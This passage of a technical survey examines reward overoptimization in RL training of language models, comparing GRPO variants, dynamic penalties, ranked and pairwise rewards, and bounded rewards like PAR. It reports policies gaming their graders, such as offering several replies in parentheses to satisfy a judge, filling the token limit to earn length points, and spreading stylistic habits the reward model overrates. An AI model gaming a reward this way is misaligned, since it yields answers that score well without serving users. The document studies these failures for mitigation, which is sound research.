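A habit can cause overoptimization even if the reward model compares every pair of responses correctly. Suppose readers value a friendly opening at $0.1-0.4p$ points, where $p$ is the share of responses that have one, so the value falls from 0.1 as the opening becomes more common. People who compare isolated pairs would report the 0.1, and the reward model would learn it correctly. The table gives the average effect per response as the habit spreads.

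| Share of responses with the habit | Effect on proxy reward | Effect on gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.005 | 0.004 |
| 12.5% | 0.013 | 0.006 |
| 25% | 0.025 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.060 | −0.084 |

The gold reward peaks when one in eight responses has the habit, while the proxy reward keeps rising until every response has it. More preference data of the same kind wouldn't help, because the error doesn't appear in any single comparison.

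A very small bonus can produce such a habit. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, stress that under the standard objective, linear differences in reward become exponential differences in probability. In the earlier example of the warm opening line, a bonus of five times the effective KL coefficient raised its share from 1% to 60%.

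Reward models have many small stylistic preferences that could give a response extra reward. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested a preference model on pairs of responses that differ mainly in one feature, such as padding. The model disagreed with the majority of people in 39.4% of these tests. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that reward models also respond to how closely a text resembles a particular language model's style. This resemblance explained only about 1% of the variation in reward rankings on average (4% to 16% for some models), but even a weak preference matters if it favors the same style on every prompt.

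OpenAI had this problem in a released product, though it doesn't say which training algorithm it used. Its report *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces its models' growing fondness for creature metaphors to a reward for ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, that reward tended to score responses containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other responses to the same problem. The personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy prompt as with it. Model-written examples then carried the habit into later training data. OpenAI says a single mention could be charming, and the habit became hard to miss only as mentions multiplied across model generations.

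Finding such habits requires many responses from the same model. Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh (2026), in *SlopBench*, sampled 18 models up to ten times on each of 112 writing tasks and measured how often a model's most common five-word opening recurred. With $p$ as the average share of that opening and $N$ as the number of samples, their score is

$$T = 100\cdot\frac{p-1/N}{1-1/N}$$

The subtraction is needed because even when all ten openings differ, each has a share of one in ten. If six out of ten samples open identically, the score is 56. The measure misses paraphrases, and because it compares only responses to the same task, it also misses an opening that a model uses once per task across many tasks.

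### Penalties that change during training

Dynalize looks for habits while the policy trains. Every five steps, GLM 5.2 receives 32 recent responses, two from each of 16 groups, labeled with their scores and the signs of their advantages. It looks for faults in responses with positive advantages, since training already discourages the others. If it finds a fault in at least two groups, it writes a description, and a second check discards the description if an existing penalty covers it. A smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, then checks every new response against all the active penalties. The training reward is

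$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{RM}}(x,y) - 0.5\sum_j h_j(x,y)$$

where $h_j$ is 1 if response $y$ has fault $j$ and 0 otherwise. A penalty therefore outweighs any bonus below half a point. Dynalize drops a penalty once none of the sampled responses triggers it.

The counseling run produced 20 penalties. Rare habits disappeared within a few steps, while the most common ones persisted at low rates. "Okay" spread just as it had without penalties until a penalty covering it took effect. Dynalize can act only on habits that have already appeared in the policy's responses.

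The story run produced 15 penalties, some for plain defects. One was for stray foreign characters and broken phrases mid-sentence, and another was for changing a character's name partway through the story. GLM 5.2 had found these defects in stories that the reward model scored above their group's average.

Dynalize finished ahead of the reward model alone on both tasks, and its best checkpoints were also better. Late in training, it led on MindEval by 0.45 points under GLM 5.2, and by 0.46 and 0.64 under the two other judges. About half of the 0.45 came from the criterion for natural, unformulaic replies. Part of that gain is by design, because the instructions for finding faults list formulaic openings and templated structure as typical examples. But Dynalize also led on the other four criteria, by 0.19 to 0.35 points.

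The penalties are too broad for habits that are a problem only when overused. The model that applies them evaluates one reply at a time, so it penalizes "Okay" even where the word fits. *Creative Priming* describes a reward that requires a response to be both good and different from the others in its group. This addresses repetition more directly, but only among responses to the same prompt.

### Longer conversations and a retrained reward model

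Baldo and colleagues tested whether a reward model detects repetition when it is given several of the policy's replies at once. The policy wrote up to four replies in a conversation with a simulated patient. The reward model scored each reply with the earlier ones included in its input, and the average score became the reward for the whole conversation.

The policy still overoptimized. MindEval scores rose and then fell as the reward model's score kept climbing. Some habits were the same as before, including asking several questions in one reply and offering menus of options. Having a repeated phrase in its input helps the reward model only if it has learned to score repetition lower, and its training conversations may have contained little repetition. The reward model also still couldn't compare one conversation with another.

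They then tried to correct the reward model by pairing high-scoring responses that triggered no penalties with responses to the same prompts that triggered at least one. This gave about 15,000 new pairs, which they added to the original 30,000 examples before training a new reward model. A fresh policy trained against it showed the same rise and fall.

Baldo and colleagues describe the habits in this run as mostly different from the earlier ones, though several look familiar, such as asking several questions at once and restating at length what the person just said. One new habit was giving replies as short as "Night." Many of the rejected responses in the new pairs were probably long-winded, so the correction may have taught the reward model to overrate brevity.

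The new reward model was 78.61% accurate on its test set, compared with 78.48% for the original. This kind of test measures accuracy on ordinary responses and reveals little about accuracy on those a policy will find after 100 steps of optimization. The experiment covers only one round of correction, so repeated rounds during training might still work better.

### A small judge for human dialogue

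An AI judge can have the same weakness even when it has a correct answer to compare against. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to predict what a person would say next in an everyday conversation. Another copy of the model judged how closely each prediction matched the meaning of the person's real reply and how much of the reply's information it included.

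They used GRPO with groups of 16 and the Dr. GRPO loss in Hugging Face's trainer. In that trainer, choosing this loss removes the division by response length, but a separate setting controls the division by the standard deviation. They don't report that setting, so these runs may not have used purely mean-centered advantages. They also give the KL coefficient as 0.001 in one place and 0.01 in another.

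The judge's score rose throughout training, to about 1.4 out of 2 for a policy that answered directly and 1.8 for one that reasoned first. People then compared 100 predictions from each policy with the real replies. The untrained model had won 36.5% of these comparisons, but neither trained policy won any. The average log-probability the model gave the real replies also fell, from −3.56 to −4.4 without reasoning and −10.2 with it.

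The policies wrote very long replies, repeated recent lines word for word and asked needless questions. They also put several possible replies in parentheses, which makes it more likely that one contains the information the judge checks for. Filters and a reward based on length stopped some of these habits, but others replaced them.

Gandhi and colleagues report, without giving figures, that all the tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model that was too expensive to use as the judge during training. Before training, the small judge's scores on ordinary replies had a correlation above 0.5 with Opus's on both criteria, but the small judge still overrated replies optimized to score well. A stronger judge can still be useful as a gold reward, since scoring an occasional checkpoint costs far less than scoring every response during training.

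### A hand-written score for legal answers

In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) chose in advance which habits to reward. They used a formula rather than a learned reward model, and it added points for legal citations, legal jargon and length. They trained Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions using standard GRPO, which divides each group's advantages by the standard deviation of its rewards, with groups of eight and a KL coefficient of 0.02. They prompted the model to end with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No", but the reward did not depend on whether it did.

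| Average over 320 test questions | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Citations per response | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| Legal terms per response | 0.09 | 1.08 |
| Words per response | 107 | 193 |
| Responses with a proper answer line | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Accuracy, counting missing answers as wrong | 50.0% | 7.2% |

Accuracy fell by 43 points, mostly because responses ended without an answer. Responses were limited to 256 tokens, but the reward kept rising with length well beyond that limit. The policy learned to use all the tokens, which left no room for the answer at the end. When the trained model did answer, it was right 65.7% of the time, but it answered only about 35 times, so the result shows very little about whether its legal reasoning got worse.

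The reward gave short, correct answers low scores. A bare "Answer: Yes" would have scored about −1.1, while the average response late in training scored about 1.0. Sahoo and Shenk calculate that a correctness reward would need a weight above 2 to make such an answer competitive. Asking the model to give its answer first would be an easier fix.

They also tested three early checkpoints and found a decline while the KL was still tiny.

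| Training step | KL | Correct answers out of 84 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.0009 | 42 |
| 30 | 0.0020 | 37 |
| 45 | 0.0073 | 28 |

The fall from 42 to 28 is a drop of 14 questions, or 17 percentage points, in a single training run. The standard error is about 7.5 points if we treat the two sets of answers as independent, so the decline is probably real but its size is uncertain. The KL may also be larger than it looks, because GRPO code commonly logs an average per token. In that case, 0.0073 would amount to about 1 nat over a 140-token response, still far below the roughly 100 nats at which Ono's smallest policy peaked. A formula that ignores correctness can reward the wrong behavior from the first step, whereas a learned reward model usually starts out partly right.

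## Does it help to keep only the order of the scores?

Several variants of GRPO use only the order of the scores in a group and ignore how far apart they are. This stops one extreme score from distorting the rest of the group. But trivial differences then count as much as large ones, and a bad response that the reward model ranks first still gets the largest advantage. In published experiments, having a judge compare responses with each other improved results much more than keeping only the order of existing scores.

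### Ways to order a group

Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, rank the $G$ responses by their reward model scores and space the advantages evenly from 2 for the best to −2 for the worst. If $\rho_i$ is the rank of response $i$, with 1 as the best, its advantage is

$$\hat A_i = 2 - \frac{4(\rho_i-1)}{G-1}$$

This takes no more calls to the reward model than GRPO does, one per response.

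A response's win rate is the share of the other responses in its group that it beats. Win rates computed from scores contain the same information as ranks. If there are no ties, a response's GOPO advantage is four times the amount by which its win rate exceeds one half. Win rates can differ from ranks when a judge compares the responses two at a time, because the judge may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Comparing every pair in a group of $G$ responses takes $G(G-1)/2$ calls to the judge, or 28 for eight responses and 120 for 16.

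Comparing the whole group with one anchor takes fewer judge calls. *Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) picks the anchor at random from the group and compares the other responses with it, which takes seven calls for a group of eight if the judge votes once per pair. A response gets an advantage of 1 if it beats the anchor in every vote and −1 otherwise, with no further normalization. If the anchor is the best response in the group, all the others get −1, including the good ones. The effect of the random choice averages out over many groups. With a consistent judge and no ties, a response's average result against the possible anchors is exactly half its GOPO advantage, so the anchor method is a noisy version of ranking.

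A knockout tournament among eight responses also takes seven calls. Luck affects the ranking here too, because the second-best response is eliminated in the first round if it meets the best one. Tournament-GRPO reduces this problem by repeating the tournament with new pairings. NVIDIA's circular comparisons take one call per response.

### What ranks change

GOPO gives scores of 1, 2, 3 and 6 the advantages −2, −0.67, 0.67 and 2, and it gives scores of 6.00, 6.01, 6.02 and 6.05 the same advantages. GRPO also gives both groups the same advantages, but its values of −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60 reflect the larger gap between the top two scores.

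Using only ranks does stop an outlier from distorting the other responses' advantages. In the earlier example of seven valid responses scoring 1 through 7 and a broken one scoring 100, GRPO gave the best valid response an advantage of −0.28, while GOPO gives it 1.43. The broken response still gets the highest advantage, 2.

In a group of $G$ responses, GOPO's squared advantages average $4(G+1)/(3(G-1))$, or 1.71 for a group of eight, while GRPO's average 1. To compare the largest advantages fairly, we rescale GOPO's so that their squares also average 1. GOPO's top response then gets an advantage of 1.53 in a group of eight and never more than 1.73, however large the group. GRPO's top response can get up to 2.65 in a group of eight and 7.9 in a group of 64.

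The disadvantage is clearest when a group contains both large and small gaps.

| Score | GRPO | GOPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | −0.58 | −2 |
| 1.01 | −0.58 | −0.67 |
| 1.02 | −0.57 | 0.67 |
| 6.00 | 1.73 | 2 |

GRPO treats the three low-scoring responses as about equally bad. GOPO makes the one scoring 1.02 more likely, although its score is barely above the worst. Using ranks magnifies small differences in every group, whereas GRPO magnifies them only when the group has no large ones.

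Choi and colleagues argue that because reward models learn from comparisons, they judge which response is better more reliably than how much better it is. That is plausible for large gaps, but when the gap is small, the order is also uncertain. Under Bradley-Terry, a response that scores 0.01 higher would win only 50.2% of comparisons. Ono and colleagues got most of their improvement from giving small gaps less weight. GOPO gives them more weight, so it should help only if the reward model mostly ranks closely scored responses correctly.

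Ranks offer little protection against the warm opening line either. Suppose half of a group of eight responses open warmly, the opening adds 0.02 points to the score, and all other score differences are smaller. The four warm responses then take the top four ranks, and their average advantage is 1.14, or 0.87 on GRPO's scale, compared with about 1 under GRPO itself.

### GOPO against GRPO

Choi and colleagues compared the two methods on Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, using groups of eight responses. The models wrote TL;DR summaries or answered chat prompts from the UltraChat dataset. GPT-5 compared the two policies' responses on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and the majority of its five verdicts decided the winner. The table averages GOPO's win rates over three sampling temperatures.

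| Model and task | All checkpoints | Last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, TL;DR | 55% | 56% |
| 1.7B, UltraChat | 51% | 52% |
| 4B, TL;DR | 53% | 51% |
| 4B, UltraChat | 53% | 54% |
| 8B, TL;DR | 57% | 56% |
| 8B, UltraChat | 53% | 57% |

GOPO had a small advantage on average, with individual results between 46% and 62%. Its proxy reward was also higher than GRPO's throughout training, on both training and held-out prompts.

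GOPO reached GRPO's final held-out proxy reward early, often in about half the steps. When GPT-5 compared GOPO's policy at that point with GRPO's final policy, GOPO won between 50% and 53% of the time in five experiments. The two policies were therefore about equally good at roughly equal proxy reward. Ranking seems to have made training faster without changing how much real quality came with a given proxy reward.

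On TL;DR, GOPO's advantage with the 4-billion-parameter model also looks like a difference in training speed. GOPO won about 56% of comparisons in the first 40% of training and about 50% in the last 30%. It kept its lead with the 8-billion-parameter model, though, so faster training may not fully explain the advantage.

GOPO's KL also rose faster, which Choi and colleagues attribute to its larger advantages. Adam should cancel most of the effect of larger advantages on step size, but at the same KL coefficient, they also make the KL penalty about 1.3 times weaker relative to the reward in a group of eight. The win rates compare policies after the same number of training steps, not at equal KL, so some of GOPO's lead may come from having moved further from the reference policy.

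With GOPO, the 1.7-billion-parameter model reached higher scores at earlier checkpoints on IFEval, a benchmark that uses a program to check whether responses follow instructions such as avoiding commas.

None of these results shows whether ranking delays overoptimization. A win rate between two policies can stay above 50% while both get worse. Testing for a decline would require comparing each policy with a fixed opponent, such as the starting model, over a much longer run.

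### Turning an image model's scores into win rates

More direct evidence about reward hacking comes from image generation. In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang and colleagues trained the image generator FLUX.1-dev against the reward model UnifiedReward, and its outputs drifted toward unnaturally dark images. When they trained again with UnifiedReward's scores converted into win rates within each group, the drift was much weaker.

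In the table's third version, a different model, UnifiedReward-Think, compared the images in pairs. UniGenBench and GenEval measure how well an image matches its prompt.

| Training reward | UniGenBench | GenEval | UnifiedReward score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 61.30 | 62.92 | 3.04 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 | 67.28 | 3.14 |
| Win rates from those scores | 64.32 | 68.13 | 3.20 |
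| Win rates from pairwise comparisons | 69.46 | 70.53 | 3.26 |

Wang and colleagues attribute the benefit to the wider spread of win rates, which run from 0 to 1 even when the scores are close together. But GRPO then normalizes the win rates, which removes the effect of their wider spread. With eight images and no ties, the advantages always run from −1.53 to 1.53, even if the images are nearly identical. Converting scores to win rates therefore can't have helped by keeping small differences small.

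Training on win rates may have worked by limiting outliers, since it lowers the largest possible advantage in a group of eight from 2.65 to 1.53. If unusually dark images scored far above the rest of their groups, this limit would slow the drift toward dark images. The policy trained on win rates also ended with a higher UnifiedReward score than the one trained on scores, so weaker optimization doesn't seem to explain the improvement.

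Most of the gain on UniGenBench came from the pairwise judge. Converting the scores added 0.7 points, and replacing them with the judge's comparisons added another 5.1. Reversing 10% of the judge's verdicts at random lowered the score by only 1.5 points. But random reversals partly cancel across prompts, so this doesn't show that the method would still work with a judge consistently biased toward dark images.

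Pairwise comparison also increased the time needed to compute rewards for each training step, from 3 to 7 seconds with groups of 8 and from 5 to 22 seconds with groups of 16. Because all these experiments involve images, they provide only tentative evidence about chat models.

### Direct comparisons of chat responses

Two papers compare several ranking methods on chat and writing prompts. *MatrixReward* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains Qwen3-8B for 480 steps, with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B as the judge. *RankBuffer* (2026) trains the same model for 200 steps, with Qwen3-30B-A3B as the judge. Both use groups of eight responses and give the judge three to five criteria for each prompt that another language model wrote beforehand.

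The table gives the average score on AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard, WildBench and WritingBench. The two columns cannot be compared with each other because the judges and training prompts differ.

| Source of the reward | Judge calls per group | *MatrixReward* average | *RankBuffer* average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate score for each response, GRPO | 8 | 54.8 | 53.1 |
| Repeated knockout tournaments | 7 per tournament | 57.8 | 56.8 |
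| Win rate over all pairs | 28 | 61.8 | 57.7 |
| Rank by win rate over all pairs | 28 | 61.5 | 56.4 |
| RankBuffer | about 9 | – | 57.3 |
| MatrixReward | 112 | 63.0 | – |

Comparing all pairs beat separate scoring by 7.0 points in the first experiment and 4.7 in the second. Keeping only the order of the win rates lowered the average slightly in both experiments, and again when Shen and colleagues repeated theirs with Qwen2.5-7B (from 48.0 to 47.7). This is a weak test of ranking, because win rates and ranks differ only when the judge's comparisons include ties or contradict each other.

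Shen and colleagues also tested GOPO with separately scored responses. It did worse than GRPO, at 53.5 against 54.8 with Qwen3-8B and 34.9 against 38.3 with Qwen2.5-7B. But the two methods differed in their scores as well as their advantages. GRPO used one overall score from the judge, while GOPO ranked responses by the total of their scores on each criterion. The totals could explain GOPO's lower results, which seem to contradict Choi's.

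In both papers, the model that provided the training reward also graded the benchmarks. The benchmark scores are therefore closer to a proxy reward than to a gold reward, and a policy could raise them by learning that judge's preferences. In the *MatrixReward* experiment, switching from separate scores to win rates raised the AlpacaEval score from 63.9 to 83.6 and the Arena-Hard score from 33.1 to 40.0, but raised the WildBench and WritingBench scores by only 0.4 and 1.0 points. The larger gains were on the two benchmarks that, like the training reward, have the judge compare one response with another. In the *RankBuffer* experiment, the gains were more even, at 2.3 to 3.3 points on the three benchmarks other than AlpacaEval. An independent judge would show how much of either improvement was real.

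### MatrixReward and its cost

MatrixReward compares every pair of responses on each criterion, which gives each response one win rate per criterion. A criterion gets more weight if its win rates vary widely within the group and don't repeat the pattern of another criterion's win rates. The method combines this weight with the importance assigned to the criterion when it was written.

It then constructs two imaginary responses, one with the group's best value on every criterion and one with the worst. If $D_i^+$ and $D_i^-$ are a real response's distances from the best and the worst, its reward is

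$$r_i = \frac{D_i^-}{D_i^+ + D_i^-}$$

plus a point for correct formatting. GRPO normalizes these rewards as usual.

Judging each criterion separately didn't help by itself. When Shen and colleagues replaced the distance formula with a weighted average of the win rates, the benchmark average fell to 59.8, below the 61.8 from a single overall verdict on each pair. Pairwise judging mattered more, since the average was 57.9 when they built the same kind of reward from separate scores on each criterion.

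MatrixReward used 2 billion judge tokens over the run, compared with 0.07 billion for separate scoring. Judging all criteria in a single call per pair reduced this to 0.52 billion and still gave an average of 62.2.

### RankBuffer and its moving standard

RankBuffer reduces judge compute by reusing earlier responses. For each prompt, it stores a short list of responses ordered from worst to best, starting with four from Nectar, a dataset of ranked answers. The judge uses one call to place each new response between two stored ones. If several new responses land in the same interval, one more call ranks them. Over the whole run, RankBuffer averaged about nine calls per group. It used 89 million judge tokens, compared with 201 million for comparing all pairs and 25 million for scoring each response separately.

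The list changes as the policy improves. A new response that beats every entry can become the new top entry, and the method adds another response to crowded intervals and removes entries that are no longer useful. By the last of four passes through the prompts, policy-written responses that the method had added at the top made up 82% of the highest tenth of the lists.

Updating the list seems useful when the stored responses come from elsewhere, since freezing it after the first pass lowered the average by 2.3 points. A related method that compared each new response with seven fixed answers from Nectar averaged 51.6, less than GRPO with separate scores, possibly because the policy soon beat all seven, which would give every response in the group the same score. But when the list began with the policy's own responses, freezing it raised the average by 1.2 points, so differences of a point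 or two in this experiment may be due to chance.

The list isn't an outside standard of quality, because if the judge overrates a habit, responses with that habit become the top entries. RankBuffer also discards how far apart the responses are on the list. It converts their final order into evenly spaced rewards, so eight responses that all fall in one interval get the same set of advantages as eight spread from the bottom of the list to the top.

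### Evidence for the anchor method

Jia and colleagues developed their anchor method for creative writing, where they had seen models add long explanations of how well a piece met the user's requirements, even when it didn't. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model with the anchor method and compared it with GRPO using a scalar reward model. According to an evaluation reward model, the anchor run improved steadily and was much more resistant to reward hacking.

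The anchor run also used a different reward model, a generative one that writes principles and a critique for each pair before scoring both responses from 0 to 10. The improvement could come from this reward model rather than from how the method computes advantages. Testing the anchor separately would require running GRPO on win rates from the same reward model.

### Why win rates define a contest

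Each comparison within a group awards one point, which goes to the winner or is split evenly in a tie, so the group's average win rate is always one half and training can't increase it. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* shows that the true gradient of the average win rate is zero, and that GRPO instead trains the model to produce responses that beat the others in their group.

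The same paper proves that GRPO amplifies win rates relative to other parts of the reward. Suppose each of $K$ responses earns $f_k$, which depends only on its own text, plus $\lambda$ times its win rate $w_k$. The mean-centered advantage is

$$A_k = \big(f_k - \operatorname{mean}(f)\big) + \lambda\big(w_k - \tfrac12\big)$$

Subtracting the mean of $f$ cancels $1/K$ of each response's own contribution, because that mean includes $f_k$. The mean win rate is a constant, so subtracting it doesn't reduce the win rate's contribution. On average, the update therefore gives $f$ a weight of $(K-1)/K$ and the win rate a weight of $\lambda$. The win rate's weight relative to $f$ is then $\lambda K/(K-1)$ rather than $\lambda$.

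The factor is 2 in groups of two, 1.14 in groups of eight and 1.07 in groups of 16. If the win rate is the whole reward, the factor changes only the size of the steps. It matters when a developer adds another term, such as a length penalty, because changing the group size then also changes the balance between the win rate and that term.

If the judge's preferences are consistent and there is no KL penalty, the only stable policy in the contest is to always answer a prompt with the response that beats every other. When win rates are computed from a reward model's scores, that is the highest-scoring response, which is also where maximizing the scores would lead. If that response is an exploit, using ranks or win rates changes how training reaches it, but training still ends there.

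A pairwise judge's preferences can be inconsistent. For example, it might prefer concise answers to thorough ones, thorough to friendly, and friendly to concise. When most responses are concise, friendly ones win more often, so training makes them more common. Thorough answers then start to replace the friendly ones, and concise answers later replace the thorough ones. The policy can keep changing without getting better by any measure. The paper proves that the update from such pairwise comparisons is not, in general, the gradient of any objective.

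Training is also harder to monitor, because the average win rate within a group is always one half, whether the policy is improving, cycling or exploiting the judge. A researcher using a scalar reward model can log the original scores as well. With a pairwise judge, the simplest substitute is to compare each checkpoint's responses with those of the starting policy.

GRPO weakens a diversity bonus, an obvious remedy for repeated habits, because when two responses differ, both earn the bonus and raise the group mean that GRPO subtracts. A bonus based on pairwise differences keeps none of its proper weight in groups of two, a third in groups of four and three sevenths in groups of eight. The paper's alternative, Team-GRPO, credits each response with the change it makes to the group's average reward.

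In an experiment with a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, each response's reward was its reward model score multiplied by a factor that rose with the response's distance from the rest of the group. With groups of eight, GRPO lowered the number of different answers in ten samples from 4.33 to 3.51, while Team-GRPO raised it to 4.55. The quality of a single answer was slightly higher with GRPO. Team-GRPO can't replace GRPO for win rates because no response can change the group's average win rate, so the policy would have nothing to learn from.

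## Does it help to bound the scores?

A bounded reward has a maximum, so a response that already scores close to it can gain little more. With PPO, bounding the reward model's scores prevented several severe cases of overoptimization. With GRPO it has helped much less, probably because dividing by the standard deviation of each group's rewards magnifies the differences that remain near the bound.

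### A sigmoid in place of the raw score

*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* proposes a bounded reward called Preference As Reward, or PAR. For each prompt, the method samples $M$ responses from the reference policy, scores them with the reward model, and computes

$$r_{\text{PAR}}(x,y) = \frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y_{\text{ref}}^m)\big)$$

One way to bound the score is to apply a sigmoid to the difference between the reward for the new response and the reward for a reference response. Under Bradley-Terry, the result is the probability, according to the reward model, that a reader would prefer the new response to the reference. It averages 0.5 at the start of training, when the policy and the reference model are the same, and can never exceed 1.

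The design follows three principles. The reward should have an upper bound, because very high scores tend to be wrong. It should rise steeply at first and then level off, so that the policy learns quickly while the scores are still reliable. It should also depend on the score relative to a reference response, which removes the arbitrary offset in each prompt's scores.

The researchers tested these ideas by training Gemma2-2B with PPO on the UltraFeedback dataset. Their reward model correctly predicted about 70% of held-out preferences. Its implied preference probabilities matched the win rates from an AI judge up to about 0.8, but above that the win rate fell. A probability of 0.8 corresponds to a score 1.4 points above the reference. The sigmoid's slope there is still 64% of its value at the reference score, so much of PAR's flattening happens after the scores have become unreliable. The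 researchers don't settle how soon the curve should level off.

In their PPO code, the bound changes the balance between the reward and the KL penalty, whose coefficient is 0.005. Improving from 0 to 1 point above the reference adds 0.23 to the reward, which offsets the penalty for 46 nats of KL divergence. Improving from 5 to 6 points adds only 0.004, which offsets 0.8 nats. With raw scores, either improvement would offset 200 nats. The code also divides advantages by their standard deviation across the batch, so the bound doesn't simply make every update smaller.

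The bound also limits how far the best policy under the standard objective can be from the reference. PAR can rise by at most 0.5 from its starting average, so with a KL coefficient of 0.005, the KL divergence is at most 0.5/0.005 = 100 nats.

The researchers also stress that PPO's critic learns more steadily when its targets are bounded, and the critic's loss was indeed more stable with PAR. Their proof adds little, though, because it allows the variance of the return to be as high as one million. The limit is $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $\gamma$ is the rate at which PPO discounts later rewards, and they set $\gamma$ to 0.999.

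After one pass through the training prompts, PAR's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was at least 5 percentage points higher than those of the other methods. Minmax, which rescales scores by the lowest and highest seen so far, and WARM, which averages the weights of several reward models, came closest. Both methods' win rates fell during a second pass, while PAR's stayed high. Minmax also keeps rewards between 0 and 1, but the raw score that maps to 1 rises whenever the policy gets a higher score than before.

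Two simpler methods also reduced reward hacking. One capped the raw score at a fixed value, and the other raised the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1. PAR had a higher win rate than the stronger KL penalty at a similar proxy reward. PAR worked about as well with one reference response per prompt as with ten, but a sigmoid of the raw score with no reference did much worse.

PAR mostly preserved quality and did little to raise its peak. The researchers say its main advantage is that it makes the choice of when to stop training less critical.

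### What group normalization does to the sigmoid

GRPO normalizes the sigmoid's output again. The table treats the two familiar example groups as scores relative to a reference response.

| | Scores of 1, 2, 3, 6 | Scores of 6.00, 6.01, 6.02, 6.05 |
|---|---|---|
| After the sigmoid | 0.73, 0.88, 0.95, 1.00 | all between 0.9975 and 0.9977 |
| GRPO advantages, raw scores | −1.07, −0.53, 0, 1.60 | −1.07, −0.53, 0, 1.60 |
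| GRPO advantages, after the sigmoid | −1.58, −0.10, 0.61, 1.06 | −1.08, −0.53, 0.01, 1.60 |
| Mean-centered advantages, after the sigmoid | −0.16, −0.01, 0.06, 0.11 | all within 0.0001 of zero |

In the widely spread group, the sigmoid still changes the advantages after normalization. The best response's advantage falls from 1.60 to 1.06, while the worst response's becomes more negative, from −1.07 to −1.58. Training then discourages bad responses more strongly and reinforces the highest-scoring one less, which is sensible if the highest scores are the least reliable.

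The sigmoid has almost no effect in the bunched group because it is nearly linear over a range of 0.05 points, and normalization cancels any linear change. Normalization generally alters the effect of a nonlinear change but does not remove it, as *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes for a different reward transformation.

The sigmoid's curvature survives, but its slowdown at high scores doesn't. Well above the reference, $\sigma(z)$ is close to $1-e^{-z}$, and the normalized advantage becomes

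$$\hat A_i \approx \frac{\operatorname{mean}(e^{-z})-e^{-z_i}}{\operatorname{std}(e^{-z})}$$

Adding $c$ points to every score multiplies both the numerator and the denominator of the advantage by $e^{-c}$, so the factor cancels. Responses that average 5 points above the reference therefore get the same advantages as responses that average 10 points above it with the same gaps between scores. With mean-centering alone, each additional point would shrink the advantages by a factor of about 2.7.

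The bound does protect against outliers within a group. In the earlier group, with seven valid responses scoring 1 through 7 and a broken one scoring 100, the best valid response had an advantage of −0.28. If we subtract a reference score of 4 from each score and apply the sigmoid before computing advantages, that advantage becomes 1.09. The broken response still has the highest advantage, at 1.22, but the update no longer pushes down the probability of the best valid response.

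Experiments with other bounded rewards show that a bound guarantees little once GRPO divides by the group's spread. Wang's prediction rewards in ALFWorld were bounded, yet they dominated training. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) describes a recommendation model whose reward, between 0 and 1, is the share of people who named the recommended item. If only one response in a group matches a named item, it gets the same advantage whether one person in 40 named that item or all 40 did. One such run diverged, with its KL rising from 0.6 to 47 after about 850 steps. However, another model trained normally once the researchers controlled response length, so they regard this amplification as a worst case.

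### PAR with GRPO

The reward-shaping study also trained four models on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dialogue dataset, using both PPO and GRPO. GPT-5-nano judged how often each policy beat its starting model.

| Starting model | PPO, raw scores | PPO, PAR | GRPO, raw scores | GRPO, PAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | win rate gradually falls after about 10,000 steps | steady improvement | stable, mild late divergence | stable, mild late divergence |
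| Gemma2-9B | win rate falls to zero | stable | mild late decline | mild late decline |
| Llama3.1-8B | sharp collapse | win rate stays above 60% | win rate falls from about 68% to 52% | same divergence, ends near 62% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | gradual improvement | gradual improvement | ends near 84% | ends near 81% |

With PPO, PAR prevented all three declines. With GRPO, it clearly helped only Llama, where it reduced the decline without preventing it. It made no clear difference with either Gemma model and finished slightly lower with Qwen. PAR gave the Gemma models the same large benefit with A2C, which has a critic like PPO. With Gemma2-2B, the A2C win rate dropped to 40% with raw scores but stayed near 74% with PAR.

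We would expect this pattern from the arithmetic, since GRPO has no critic to stabilize and its division by the group's standard deviation restores the differences that bounding flattens. The evidence is not conclusive, because overoptimization in GRPO's raw-score runs was milder on the Gemma models, so PAR had less to fix. GRPO also trained Llama with a learning rate ten times PPO's, which could explain why that run overoptimized so clearly and why PAR couldn't stop it.

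Human judgments suggest that the AI judge, GPT-5-nano, was reasonable. Two of the researchers judged 200 comparisons from the Gemma2-2B run with PPO and PAR, and gave the policy win rates of 70.0% and 71.5%, close to the AI judge's 68.5%. On individual comparisons, they agreed with the AI judge about three quarters of the time.

In *GEOALIGN*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) independently tested PAR as a baseline for their own method. They trained two Qwen3 models with GRPO. For dialogue, they used groups of eight and the learned reward model ArmoRM; for math, they used groups of 16 and right-or-wrong rewards. An AI judge scored the dialogue results from 0 to 1.

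| Task and model | GRPO | GRPO with PAR |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue, 1.7B | 0.835 | 0.849 |
| Dialogue, 4B | 0.867 | 0.876 |
| Math, 1.7B | 39.8 | 39.3 |
| Math, 4B | 54.8 | 55.0 |

The math results give a rough idea of the noise, because PAR should have changed nothing there. With only two possible rewards, any transformation that keeps their order leads to the same normalized advantages.

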